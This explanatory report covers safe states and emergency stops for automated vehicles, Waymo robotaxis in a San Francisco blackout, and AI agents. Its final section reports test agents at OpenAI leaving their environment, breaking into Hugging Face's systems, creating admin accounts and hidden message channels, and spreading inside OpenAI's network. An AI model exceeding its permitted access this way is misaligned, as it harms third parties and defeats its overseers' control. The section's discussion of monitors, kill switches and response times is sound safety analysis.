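With City Safety off and hard braking suppressed, the operator was the main protection in an emergency. Uber told its operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. Video from inside the car shows that the Tempe operator looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She had put her phone there, and it was streaming a video. She looked down about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and looked up again with one second left.

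The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it seldom fails.

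Complacency makes a human trigger less effective as the AI gets better. Suppose an operator misses one in ten of the software's dangerous errors. If the software later makes only a tenth as many errors, but the operator misses six in ten of them, uncorrected errors fall by just 40%. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

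Phone use by operators was also a foreseeable risk before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although supervisors seldom checked the video. In autumn 2017 it nevertheless replaced two-person crews with single operators, which let it run more cars. After the crash, Uber restored the second person and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

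### Ten seconds under UN Regulation No. 157

A test operator must watch the road all the time, but UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars whose drivers may do something else while the automation keeps the car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The regulation first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

When the automation reaches a situation it cannot handle, the car issues a transition demand, a warning for the driver to take over. The automation must keep driving in the meantime. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver has not responded after ten seconds, the car may begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

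The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. These checks can detect a driver who has fallen asleep, but a driver absorbed in a film may still pass them by blinking and moving.

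If the driver never responds, the formula used for the warehouse truck also gives the car's stopping distance, with the ten-second wait as the reaction time. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the car travels 361 m during the wait and another 163 m while braking.

| Speed | Distance during the ten-second wait | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total | Time until the car stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
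| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

A car can usually meet this requirement at the end of the motorway, because the map shows the end in advance. The regulation requires the car to issue the demand early enough to stop before a planned event even if the driver doesn't respond, which means at least 524 m ahead at 130 km/h. But if the sensors detect a stationary lorry 200 m ahead, the car would reach it in 5.5 seconds at that speed, before the ten seconds were up. The automation itself has to brake or steer around the lorry, so handover cannot serve as the safe state in this case.

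The ten seconds also depend on the automation still working well enough to drive. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.75 m lane has about 0.9 m to spare on each side. If the steering froze at 130 km/h with the car pointing one degree off the lane's direction, the car would drift sideways at 0.63 m/s and cross the line in about 1.5 seconds. Regulation No. 157 lets the car start the minimal-risk manoeuvre at once after a severe failure, but something still has to steer for the nine seconds it takes to brake from that speed. Like an aircraft, the car therefore needs a fallback controller that survives the failure and takes over before the driver can.

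### How quickly, and how well, drivers resume control

*Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 experiments and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to begin steering or braking. They were slower when they held a device or did a task that required looking away from the road, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover. In Tempe, the audible alert left the operator 0.2 seconds, which was too little time even for a driver much faster than average.

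Takeover times vary widely, so ten seconds is too short for some drivers, even though the average suggests it is generous. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between two and 26 seconds. Under Regulation No. 157, if a driver travelling at 130 km/h took 15 seconds, the car would already be braking and would have slowed to 58 km/h, possibly among traffic moving more than twice as fast.

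A modest shift in the typical driver can therefore cause a large rise in late responses. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow responses. With median m and spread σ, the proportion of drivers who need more than ten seconds is

P = 1 − Φ((ln 10 − ln m) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 3 seconds and σ = 0.5, fewer than one driver in 100 is late. With m = 5 seconds and σ = 0.6, about one in eight is. These values are illustrative, but the second pair is not far-fetched for drivers who are reading or watching a film.

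Drivers may also need time to drive well after they take the controls. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to Manual*, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to regain steady control of their position in the lane. A car at 130 km/h travels at least 1.2 km in that time. Designers can't make up for a late warning by making it more urgent. *"Take Over!"* (Gold and colleagues, 2013) compared warnings given five and seven seconds before an obstacle, and the drivers with less time decided faster but generally handled the situation worse.

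People in a simulator expect something to happen and know that they cannot be hurt. Research on complacency suggests that drivers who have used faultless automation for months may respond more slowly than they do. Handover is therefore a reasonable safe state when the car can predict the problem and keep driving until the driver is ready. Even then, the car must be able to stop by itself.

### The UN rules of June 2026

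In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules that cover automated driving far more broadly than Regulation No. 157. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement and also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA (2026) had sought public comments on a draft of the global regulation to help form the US government's position.

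Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) calls it a draft and gives the member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring after the vehicle is on the road than on pass-or-fail tests, as the co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also have their safety management audited and show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk.

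The global regulation divides automated driving features into two types, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a supplier of vehicle-security software. ADSF-1 features need a fallback user, a person who must resume control when the system asks. ADSF-2 features work without one, as in a robotaxi. An ADSF-1 feature must verify that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If that person is missing or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

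An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) refers to a gaze directed at the area relevant to the driving task, so eye-tracking probably counts as one sign of readiness. Checking gaze would be stricter than checking for blinks, but it would still miss somebody who looks at the road while thinking about something else.

The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that regulators should not underestimate the demands on people who must supervise such systems. It also argued that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. The experiments support the warning, because a driver may have to understand an unfamiliar situation within seconds of putting down a phone.

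### Whether a stop in an unsafe place counts as a failure

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters changed "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in at least one table of the global regulation. The rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should be stationary with its parking brake on. It may stop in its lane, on the hard shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space.

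A stop in a fast lane just beyond a bend could therefore qualify in the same way as a stop in a car park. Manufacturers must report a list of events, including a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. In April 2026, the engineering association SAE proposed a change to this list. SAE pointed out that the regulation does not require a report if the vehicle reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or gets into conflict with other traffic on the way. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE added that the regulation does not define an unsafe place. GlobalAutoRegs lists no decision on the proposal.

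SAE has a point about the wording. If every manufacturer decided for itself which places were unsafe, a careful company might report hundreds of stops and a careless one none, and regulators could not compare their reports. But without reports of unsafe stops, regulators would miss the cases they could learn the most from. Under a literal reading of the wording, the Cruise car successfully reached its stopped state with a woman under it. Manufacturers would presumably have to report such an injury anyway, so the missing reports would mainly be of dangerous stops that happened to cause no harm.

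An earlier proposal could help define the missing term. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes between an attainable and an expected minimal risk condition. The attainable condition is the best the vehicle can reach given everything that limits it, including faults in its driving system. The expected condition is the one it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring the driving system's limitations.

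Suppose a car's driving system loses part of its view on a motorway with a clear hard shoulder, and the car stops in the middle lane because it can no longer change lanes safely. It has reached its attainable condition but not its expected one. If manufacturers had to report every stop that fell short of the expected condition, this stop would count as a failure, but stopping in the lane because there was no shoulder would not. Regulators would still need to agree on the expected condition for each type of road, but they could settle that in advance for everyone.

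### Whether the rules require an independent trigger

The published summaries of the UN rules mention no requirement that the trigger for the safe state be independent of the driving system. The nearest provision is a June 2026 amendment to the global regulation, which requires manufacturers to describe how a feature responds to failures, including, in GlobalAutoRegs's words, "fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems, or removal of automated driving functions". Redundancy and diversity are ways of achieving independence, but a requirement to describe them is weaker than a requirement to have them. The full text may still require an independent trigger, since summaries can leave things out.

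If the summaries are complete on this point, the decision depends on the manufacturer's safety case and the people who assess it. A demanding assessor could ask what steers the car when the main computer fails, and whether the camera that checks the driver's readiness runs on the same computer. They could also ask what replaces an emergency brake that the automation switches off, a question nobody at Uber seems to have answered before the crash. A less demanding assessor might accept a description of a fallback that shares its sensors and power supply with the AI.

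The guidance on interpreting the rules could make such assessments more consistent. The UN forum is due to discuss the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the drafting group has asked for permission to prepare at least two rounds of amendments to both regulations, with final proposals due by January 2029. Those amendments could still add an explicit requirement for independence.

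## Robotaxis stopped by a power cut in San Francisco

A driver who takes over from the automation handles one car, but remote staff serve a whole fleet, so there may be too few of them even if they are ready and competent. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and robotaxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, stopped at junctions to wait for instructions. Some stayed there long enough to block buses, fire crews and an ambulance.

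### How many cars stopped, and for how long

Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses, and eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) reported that it disabled hundreds of traffic signals. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This must be a count of crossings, with many cars passing the same signals.

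In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. The count includes some stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It averages about two stops per car, though some later accounts misreported it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

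Waymo has not published how long the cars stood still. It declined to tell the city's supervisors at a March 2026 hearing, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Counting two minutes for each stop gives a total of at least 53 hours. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, so at most 64 required someone to fetch the car.

City records show that some of the delays were serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency departments, describes three incidents that hindered the fire department. The table combines these incidents with Waymo's timeline.

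| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
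| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a crew on its way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports |

Waymo says its cars had no notable problems before about 5 p.m. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, told the hearing that the trouble began almost immediately. The blocked car at the substation supports her account, but one car does not show that the fleet was already having trouble.

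SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes these figures are too low because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the outage's.

### A safe state for one car

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. When the AI is uncertain, the car may send remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and it stays where it is until they answer. The AI's own uncertainty therefore triggers the safe state, and a person has to end it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, but Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not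 mention lost connections.

For a single car, this is a sensible design. Other drivers can usually get round one stationary vehicle, and waiting for clearance would also have protected the pedestrian in the Cruise crash. The risk grows when many cars wait at once. If an ambulance has to pass ten junctions and each has a 1% chance of being blocked, it has a clear run 90% of the time. If that chance rises to 20%, the figure falls to 11%.

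A power cut that stops robotaxis also increases the need for ambulances and fire engines. On the day of the San Francisco power cut, the fire department received 801 calls, 58% more than average, partly because people were stuck in lifts. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they deal with each car separately.

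### The queue for remote staff

Suppose 20 remote staff each take one minute per request, so they can clear 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, a fleet of 800 cars sends them an average of 8 requests a minute, at unrelated times. By chance, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute about once a week, and the staff will soon catch up.

Now an outage raises the number to 60 a minute. The backlog after t minutes is

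(60 − 20) × t = 40t,

or 1,200 requests after half an hour. A car that joins the queue at that point will wait an hour. Even if no further requests came in, the staff would need that hour to work through the backlog.

The calculation assumes that new requests keep coming at the same rate, but a car that is already waiting does not ask again. In a fleet of N cars with B of them waiting, requests arrive at a rate of 60 × (1 − B/N), and the backlog stops growing when this has fallen to 20 a minute:

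B/N = 1 − 20/60 = 2/3.

In a fleet of 800, about 530 cars would be standing still at any time, each for about 27 minutes. A backlog of 1,200 would require a fleet of more than 1,800.

The number of staff on duty, m, therefore has to satisfy

m ≥ N × q × s,

where N is the number of cars exposed to the same event, q the requests per car per minute during that event, and s the minutes that each request takes. Here q is 0.075, which gives 60 staff. A company that planned for the average day would use 0.01 and arrive at 8. Even with two and a half times that number, it would have only a third of the staff it needed. Sixty is also a bare minimum, because requests arrive unevenly.

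Planning handover capacity as if the cars' requests were independent resembles the mistake in the chemical plant's common-cause calculation, where engineers multiply probabilities as if two channels failed independently. Operators must size capacity for an event that affects many cars at once, such as a power cut, because the cars' requests are then no longer independent.

Waymo said at the March hearing that it had about 70 remote staff for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If that is the whole workforce, fewer are on duty at any one time. Waymo did not add staff quickly enough in December, although Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, said it analyses demand and can increase staff accordingly.

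There had been warnings before the outage, which Waymo called a novel challenge. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) counted about 50 written fire department reports of interference by driverless cars that year. During another emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Waymo says its confirmation requests had worked well in smaller outages. That was weak evidence about a larger one, because a queue causes little trouble until requests arrive faster than they can be answered.

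### Remedies and what they cost

Hiring enough staff for the worst case is expensive. In the example, 60 people would be busy only 13% of the time on an ordinary day, so companies also have good reason to reduce the number of requests.

Operators can let the car cross junctions with failed traffic lights without asking for confirmation, but this removes a check meant to catch mistakes. If a car chose wrongly at one in 10,000 unchecked crossings, a day with 7,000 such crossings would have about a 50% chance of at least one wrong choice. A wrong choice can cause a collision, whereas an unnecessary wait usually only delays traffic.

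Telling the cars which region has lost power is a more selective way to reduce requests, because a car that knows about the outage has less reason to doubt that the signal ahead is off. But one wrong entry can mislead every car in the region, so the information should never override a signal that the car can see working.

The company also has to apply this remedy early. Suppose it cuts new requests from 60 a minute to 15, so that the backlog shrinks by 5 a minute. If the company acts after five minutes, when 200 requests are waiting, the staff need 40 minutes to clear them. If it acts after half an hour, they need four hours.

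Waymo withdrew its cars in stages, telling them to pull over and park and then returning them to its depots in waves. It did not suspend the service until almost an hour after requests surged. Tech Newsday's *Waymo suspends San Francisco robotaxi service after power outage* quotes Philip Koopman, who thinks Waymo should have suspended it as soon as the problems started. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo responded to similar criticism by saying that it wanted riders to reach their destinations and that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic.

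Koopman's rule would strand some passengers during short outages that would have caused no trouble. I would also not clear the cars from the streets at once, because reports peaked after the suspension, and a car driving to a depot must still cross dark junctions and may send a help request at each one. If the depot has lost power too, it may be a poor place to send the fleet. Parking nearby is often the better first step if the cars can find legal spaces away from emergency routes.

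Cars that cannot move by themselves have to be physically retrieved. Waymo's own crews or tow trucks fetched 62 of them, a spokesman told KQED. If ten crews each needed half an hour per car, they would retrieve 62 cars in about three hours, but 500 cars would take 25 hours. The crews would also be driving through the same congested streets.

### What Waymo changed and what regulators asked for

Waymo has introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The alert is a trigger for the whole fleet, but it depends on the cars to flag their own uncertainty. A feed of outages from the utility, or of emergencies from the city, would work without relying on the cars. City departments asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" notices to its software,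 but its representative would not commit to this at the hearing. Waymo also said it had improved staffing for major incidents, without giving numbers.

In January 2026, the CPUC asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long and why. Waymo first claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then released it. It also argued that the event raised no safety issue that the commission needed to address in its new rules. SFMTA disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises to test them, and data on the number, length and location of stops.

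In May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected to the company's expansion because stalled cars might block streets or trolley tracks, as in San Francisco. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the expansion on 14 August. Staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) oversees safe operation on public roads.

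The DMV had adopted new rules in April. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the department can now restrict a fleet's size or hours of operation. Companies must also report "immobilizations" and whether several cars were immobilised at once. But the term covers only cars that stop in an active lane and must be retrieved or driven by a human, on site or remotely. By Waymo's account, more than 96% of the stops in December would not count, however long the cars blocked a junction.

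The committee describes licence and training requirements for remote assistants, but mentions no minimum number of staff or limit on how long a car may wait for an answer. Missy Cummings of George Mason University had argued that the outage showed the need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

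### Who else can move a stopped car

In December, people outside the company could move a car, but they usually needed the company's help. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external microphone and speaker. If remote staff cannot move the car either, they may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved, but city records show at least four incidents.

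The procedure fails when nobody at the company answers. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive. The company attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests from its cars. But the dispatchers' calls totaled only 2 hours and 36 minutes, enough to keep one line busy for about half of those five hours, so a few people answering only the hotline could probably have handled them.

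Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, both by telephone and through a voice link at the car. The staff who answer must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it. Local officials can also declare an area off limits. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The deadline is for giving the instruction, so a car stuck behind another may still be there much later.

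The rules also cover manual overrides, which let a person at the scene take control of the car. Companies must explain to first responders how to use one, but the committee's phrase "when equipped with an override system" suggests that some cars may not have it. An override that works without a data connection or an answer from the company would be the most independent of these measures. A firefighter would still have to get into the car and drive it, while the fire department is already short of people.

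## Stopping AI agents that act on computer networks

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a request to another computer, and a surrounding program called the harness carries them out. An agent is harder to find than a stopped robotaxi, which a firefighter can see and get into to move, and it may have work under way in many places at once. After somebody stops the agent, the messages it has sent are still in other people's inboxes, and the jobs it has started may still be running.

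In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them a set of cybersecurity exercises called ExploitGym and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had not intended them to leave the test environment.

### Who noticed the attack, and when

The table draws on OpenAI's August technical report and a shorter OpenAI account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

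| Date | Who noticed or acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | It sees an agent exchanging unauthorised messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool, then on-call staff | The staff trace unusual network activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems, after an outage | OpenAI takes an internal service offline, revokes the agents' credentials and rebuilds the service |
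| 7 July | OpenAI | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Nobody at OpenAI | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It publicly discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | It flags unusual account activity, and OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They connect the two investigations |
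| 23 July | OpenAI | It reports all work with this family of models shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI | It stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI | It finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

The two companies made the connection by comparing what they had found. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials, the keys and tokens that give access to accounts, among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

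In the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders ended six jobs the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts the models had set up, and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages. That day, OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running and at first cut off all outbound network access from the test environment.

The two signals that led to this response came from a tool that watches account activity and from the victim, so neither depended on the agents. But the alert came six days after the intrusion ended, so stopping the agents could no longer protect Hugging Face. It could only limit what they were doing inside OpenAI's research network, where they gained further access on the day of the alert.

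OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. People investigated the June alert and let the run continue, so a faster shutdown mechanism would have made no difference then. In July, the responders did not know how significant the messages between agents were, although another team had seen some of them in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

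Three outside researchers examined part of the incident, working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra are from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They studied the agents' behaviour more than the company's response. In a summary of the findings with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) gives the number of agents involved as about 1,200 between 7 and 13 July, the period that OpenAI defined as in scope. The dates in the table are OpenAI's own.

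### What a safe state is for software

A warehouse truck does nothing more once it has stopped and its power is off. A safe state for an agent has to include what the agent has changed elsewhere, so it requires that the agent can take no further action, that nothing it started is still acting on its behalf, and that the records it was working on are consistent. Somebody also has to deal with any effects that can't be reversed, for instance by warning the people who received a false message.

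An agent might move customer records from an old database to a new one by deleting each batch from the old database before writing it to the new one. If an operator kills the agent between the two steps, that batch is in neither database, and the system is worse off than before the stop. Killing the agent this way resembles a category 0 stop, which cuts a machine's power in mid-movement. The software equivalent of a category 1 stop lets the current step finish, or has the database undo it, and then removes the agent's access. The database has to do this itself, because the agent may be what has failed.

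Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, notes that ending a process does not undo the damage it has done in other systems. Ahn therefore proposes a gate between the agent and the outside world, with a monitor that the agent does not control. The monitor returns "allow", "hold" or "stop" for each action. Minor or uncertain cases are held for a check. A clear and serious violation triggers a stop without further judgement by the model, and the agent may restart only after somebody has found the cause, verified the correction and authorised the restart.

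OpenAI's July tests resumed two days after the first security response, and agents were back on the internet a day later. Ahn's restart rule might have prevented this if investigators had understood the cause. The proposal is conceptual, and Ahn reports no implementation, experiment or measured response time.

### Five ways to stop an agent

In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sort emergency stops by the level at which they act. The levels range from the hardware and buildings that run an AI to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Each level also offers narrow and broad measures. For example, an intervention owner at the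 network level can block one address or disconnect many, and one at the infrastructure level can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

The table applies this to five measures and lists their typical owners. Several of the entries on what continues come from failure scenarios in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a hazard analysis of AI agents inside an AI company.

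| Measure | What it stops | What continues afterwards | Who holds the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the process | The agent's next action | Jobs it has started; half-finished changes; locks on shared files | The company that runs the agent |
| Revoke credentials | New access to the services concerned | The process itself; sessions that services still accept; other accounts | The services that issued the credentials, such as a bank or cloud provider |
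| Cut the network | New requests and replies | Work on the same machine; jobs already running elsewhere | The network team, or the cloud or internet provider |
| Freeze computing resources | Everything on the chosen machines | Copies and jobs on other machines | The cloud provider or data-centre operator |
| Roll back changes | Nothing by itself | The agent, if it is still running; messages and payments already sent | The owner of each affected system |

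Halting the process is the quickest measure if the company knows where the agent is running. Many servers automatically restart programs that stop, so the operator has to turn off automatic restarts too. The agent may also have created scheduled tasks or started other programs, called child processes, that keep running after its own process ends.

Revoking credentials works even when nobody can find the agent's process, because the service refuses the agent's requests wherever they come from. It fails if the list of credentials is incomplete. OpenAI had to find and remove 22 administrator accounts that it had not created, so revoking only the credentials it had issued would have left those accounts in place.

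Designers can cut an agent's network connections in two places. The model often runs on an AI provider's servers while the harness runs on the customer's. Cutting the link between them prevents new decisions, while cutting the harness off from the outside world prevents new actions. If the customer runs a downloaded copy of the model on its own computers, the provider has no way to stop the agent.

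Freezing a machine suspends it without erasing its memory, so investigators can still examine what the agent was doing. It also stops child processes on that machine. But the machine may be running other people's work, and a frozen program may hold a lock that keeps programs that are still running waiting.

Rolling back should normally come after the other measures, because an agent that is still active may repeat the change as soon as somebody has reversed it. Restoring a backup also deletes any correct work staff have done since it was made, and copies of the wrong data may already have reached other systems. Carlucci and colleagues include a scenario in which the correction adds to the damage because nobody has accounted for all the side effects of the original error.

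The measures work best together. A company might first block outgoing actions, then freeze the machines, revoke the credentials, search for remaining jobs and accounts, and only then repair the records.

### An agent that pays invoices

A company might use an agent to read suppliers' invoices, compare them with orders and instruct the bank to pay. The agent's failure modes need different safe states. The entries are illustrative.

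| Failure mode | Safe state | Trigger that does not depend on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts a forged invoice | Hold the payment until a person has checked the account | The bank finds that the account is not on a list that the agent cannot edit |
| The agent pays an invoice twice | Reject the second payment | The payment system finds the invoice number in its own records |
| The agent sends payments in a loop | Reduced capability: the agent may read invoices but not pay | A counter at the bank passes a limit |
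| The agent fails halfway through a bookkeeping entry | Undo the unfinished entry | The database receives no completion signal in time |
| The agent goes silent | Handover: staff pay urgent invoices by hand | A timer expires before the daily payment run |
| A wrong payment has already gone out | Limit the loss: ask the bank for a recall and block further payments to that account | A separate program compares bank statements with approved orders |

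Stopping an agent does not reverse payments it has already sent. Recalling a payment usually depends on the recipient's bank, and often on the recipient, who may have already moved the money. Stopping the agent may slow the recall if only the agent has a record of its payments, so the log has to be kept where the agent cannot alter it. A person should also approve each correction, because if a supplier has noticed a double payment and returned the money, an automatic reversal would take it back a second time.

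The company can do more before the money leaves. Suppose the agent gets into a loop and sends six payments a minute, averaging $500 each. The loss after t minutes is

6 × 500 × t = 3,000t dollars,

or $30,000 after ten minutes. If the loop starts in the evening and nobody notices for twelve hours, the loss is $2.16 million. With a limit of $10,000 a day for automatic payments, enforced by the bank, the loss overnight is at most $20,000, because the loop can use up two days' allowances.

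A delay helps where a limit is impractical. If payments to new accounts are held for 24 hours, and a separate program checks them against approved orders every morning, staff can cancel a wrong payment before it goes out. New suppliers then receive their first payment a day late. Staff also need a way to individually approve payments that cannot wait, such as wages due that day.

None of these triggers catches everything. The list of permitted accounts is an output monitor, so it passes a payment to a genuine supplier for ten times the right amount. The comparison with bank statements, a state monitor, would find that error, but only after the payment. If the agent can add accounts to the list, a forged invoice may be enough to defeat the first trigger.

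Switching the agent off completely would address most of the problems in the table, but suppliers and staff would go unpaid if nobody took over its work. As with the insulin pump, the better first response is often to remove the agent's dangerous permissions and let it continue the rest of its work.

### How many actions fit into the response time

The number of actions that agents take before somebody stops them is

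A = N × r × t,

where N is the number of agents, r the actions per agent per minute and t the response time in minutes. If 1,000 agents each take 6 actions a minute and the response takes ten minutes, they perform

1,000 × 6 × 10 = 60,000 actions.

Most of these may be harmless, such as opening a file. But if one in 10,000 does irreversible damage, the company should expect six such actions. To keep the expected number below one, it has to respond in under 100 seconds, which leaves a person little time to read an alert, let alone investigate it.

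OpenAI's new procedure is slower than that. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. At the rate in the example, 1,000 agents could take 360,000 actions in that hour. The rule is still a change from June, because staff are now expected to pause activity when they are unsure. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, and the company's long-term aim is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

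OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, early enough even for the one-hour procedure. But the company improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour knowing what had happened, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitoring would give such early warning of a different kind of incident.

False alarms are also a problem for automatic stops. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts on its internal coding agents in five months, or six to seven a day. If each alert paused the work for half an hour, the agents would be idle for more than three hours a day. OpenAI therefore has good reason to pause them only for severe alerts, but then whether an alert like the one in June stops the agents depends on how OpenAI grades it.

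The agents may also keep acting after somebody has given the order to stop. Some services accept a credential until it expires, even if its owner has revoked it in the meantime. If the agents' credentials last an hour and expire at different times, they have 30 minutes left on average, enough for

1,000 × 6 × 30 = 180,000 further actions.

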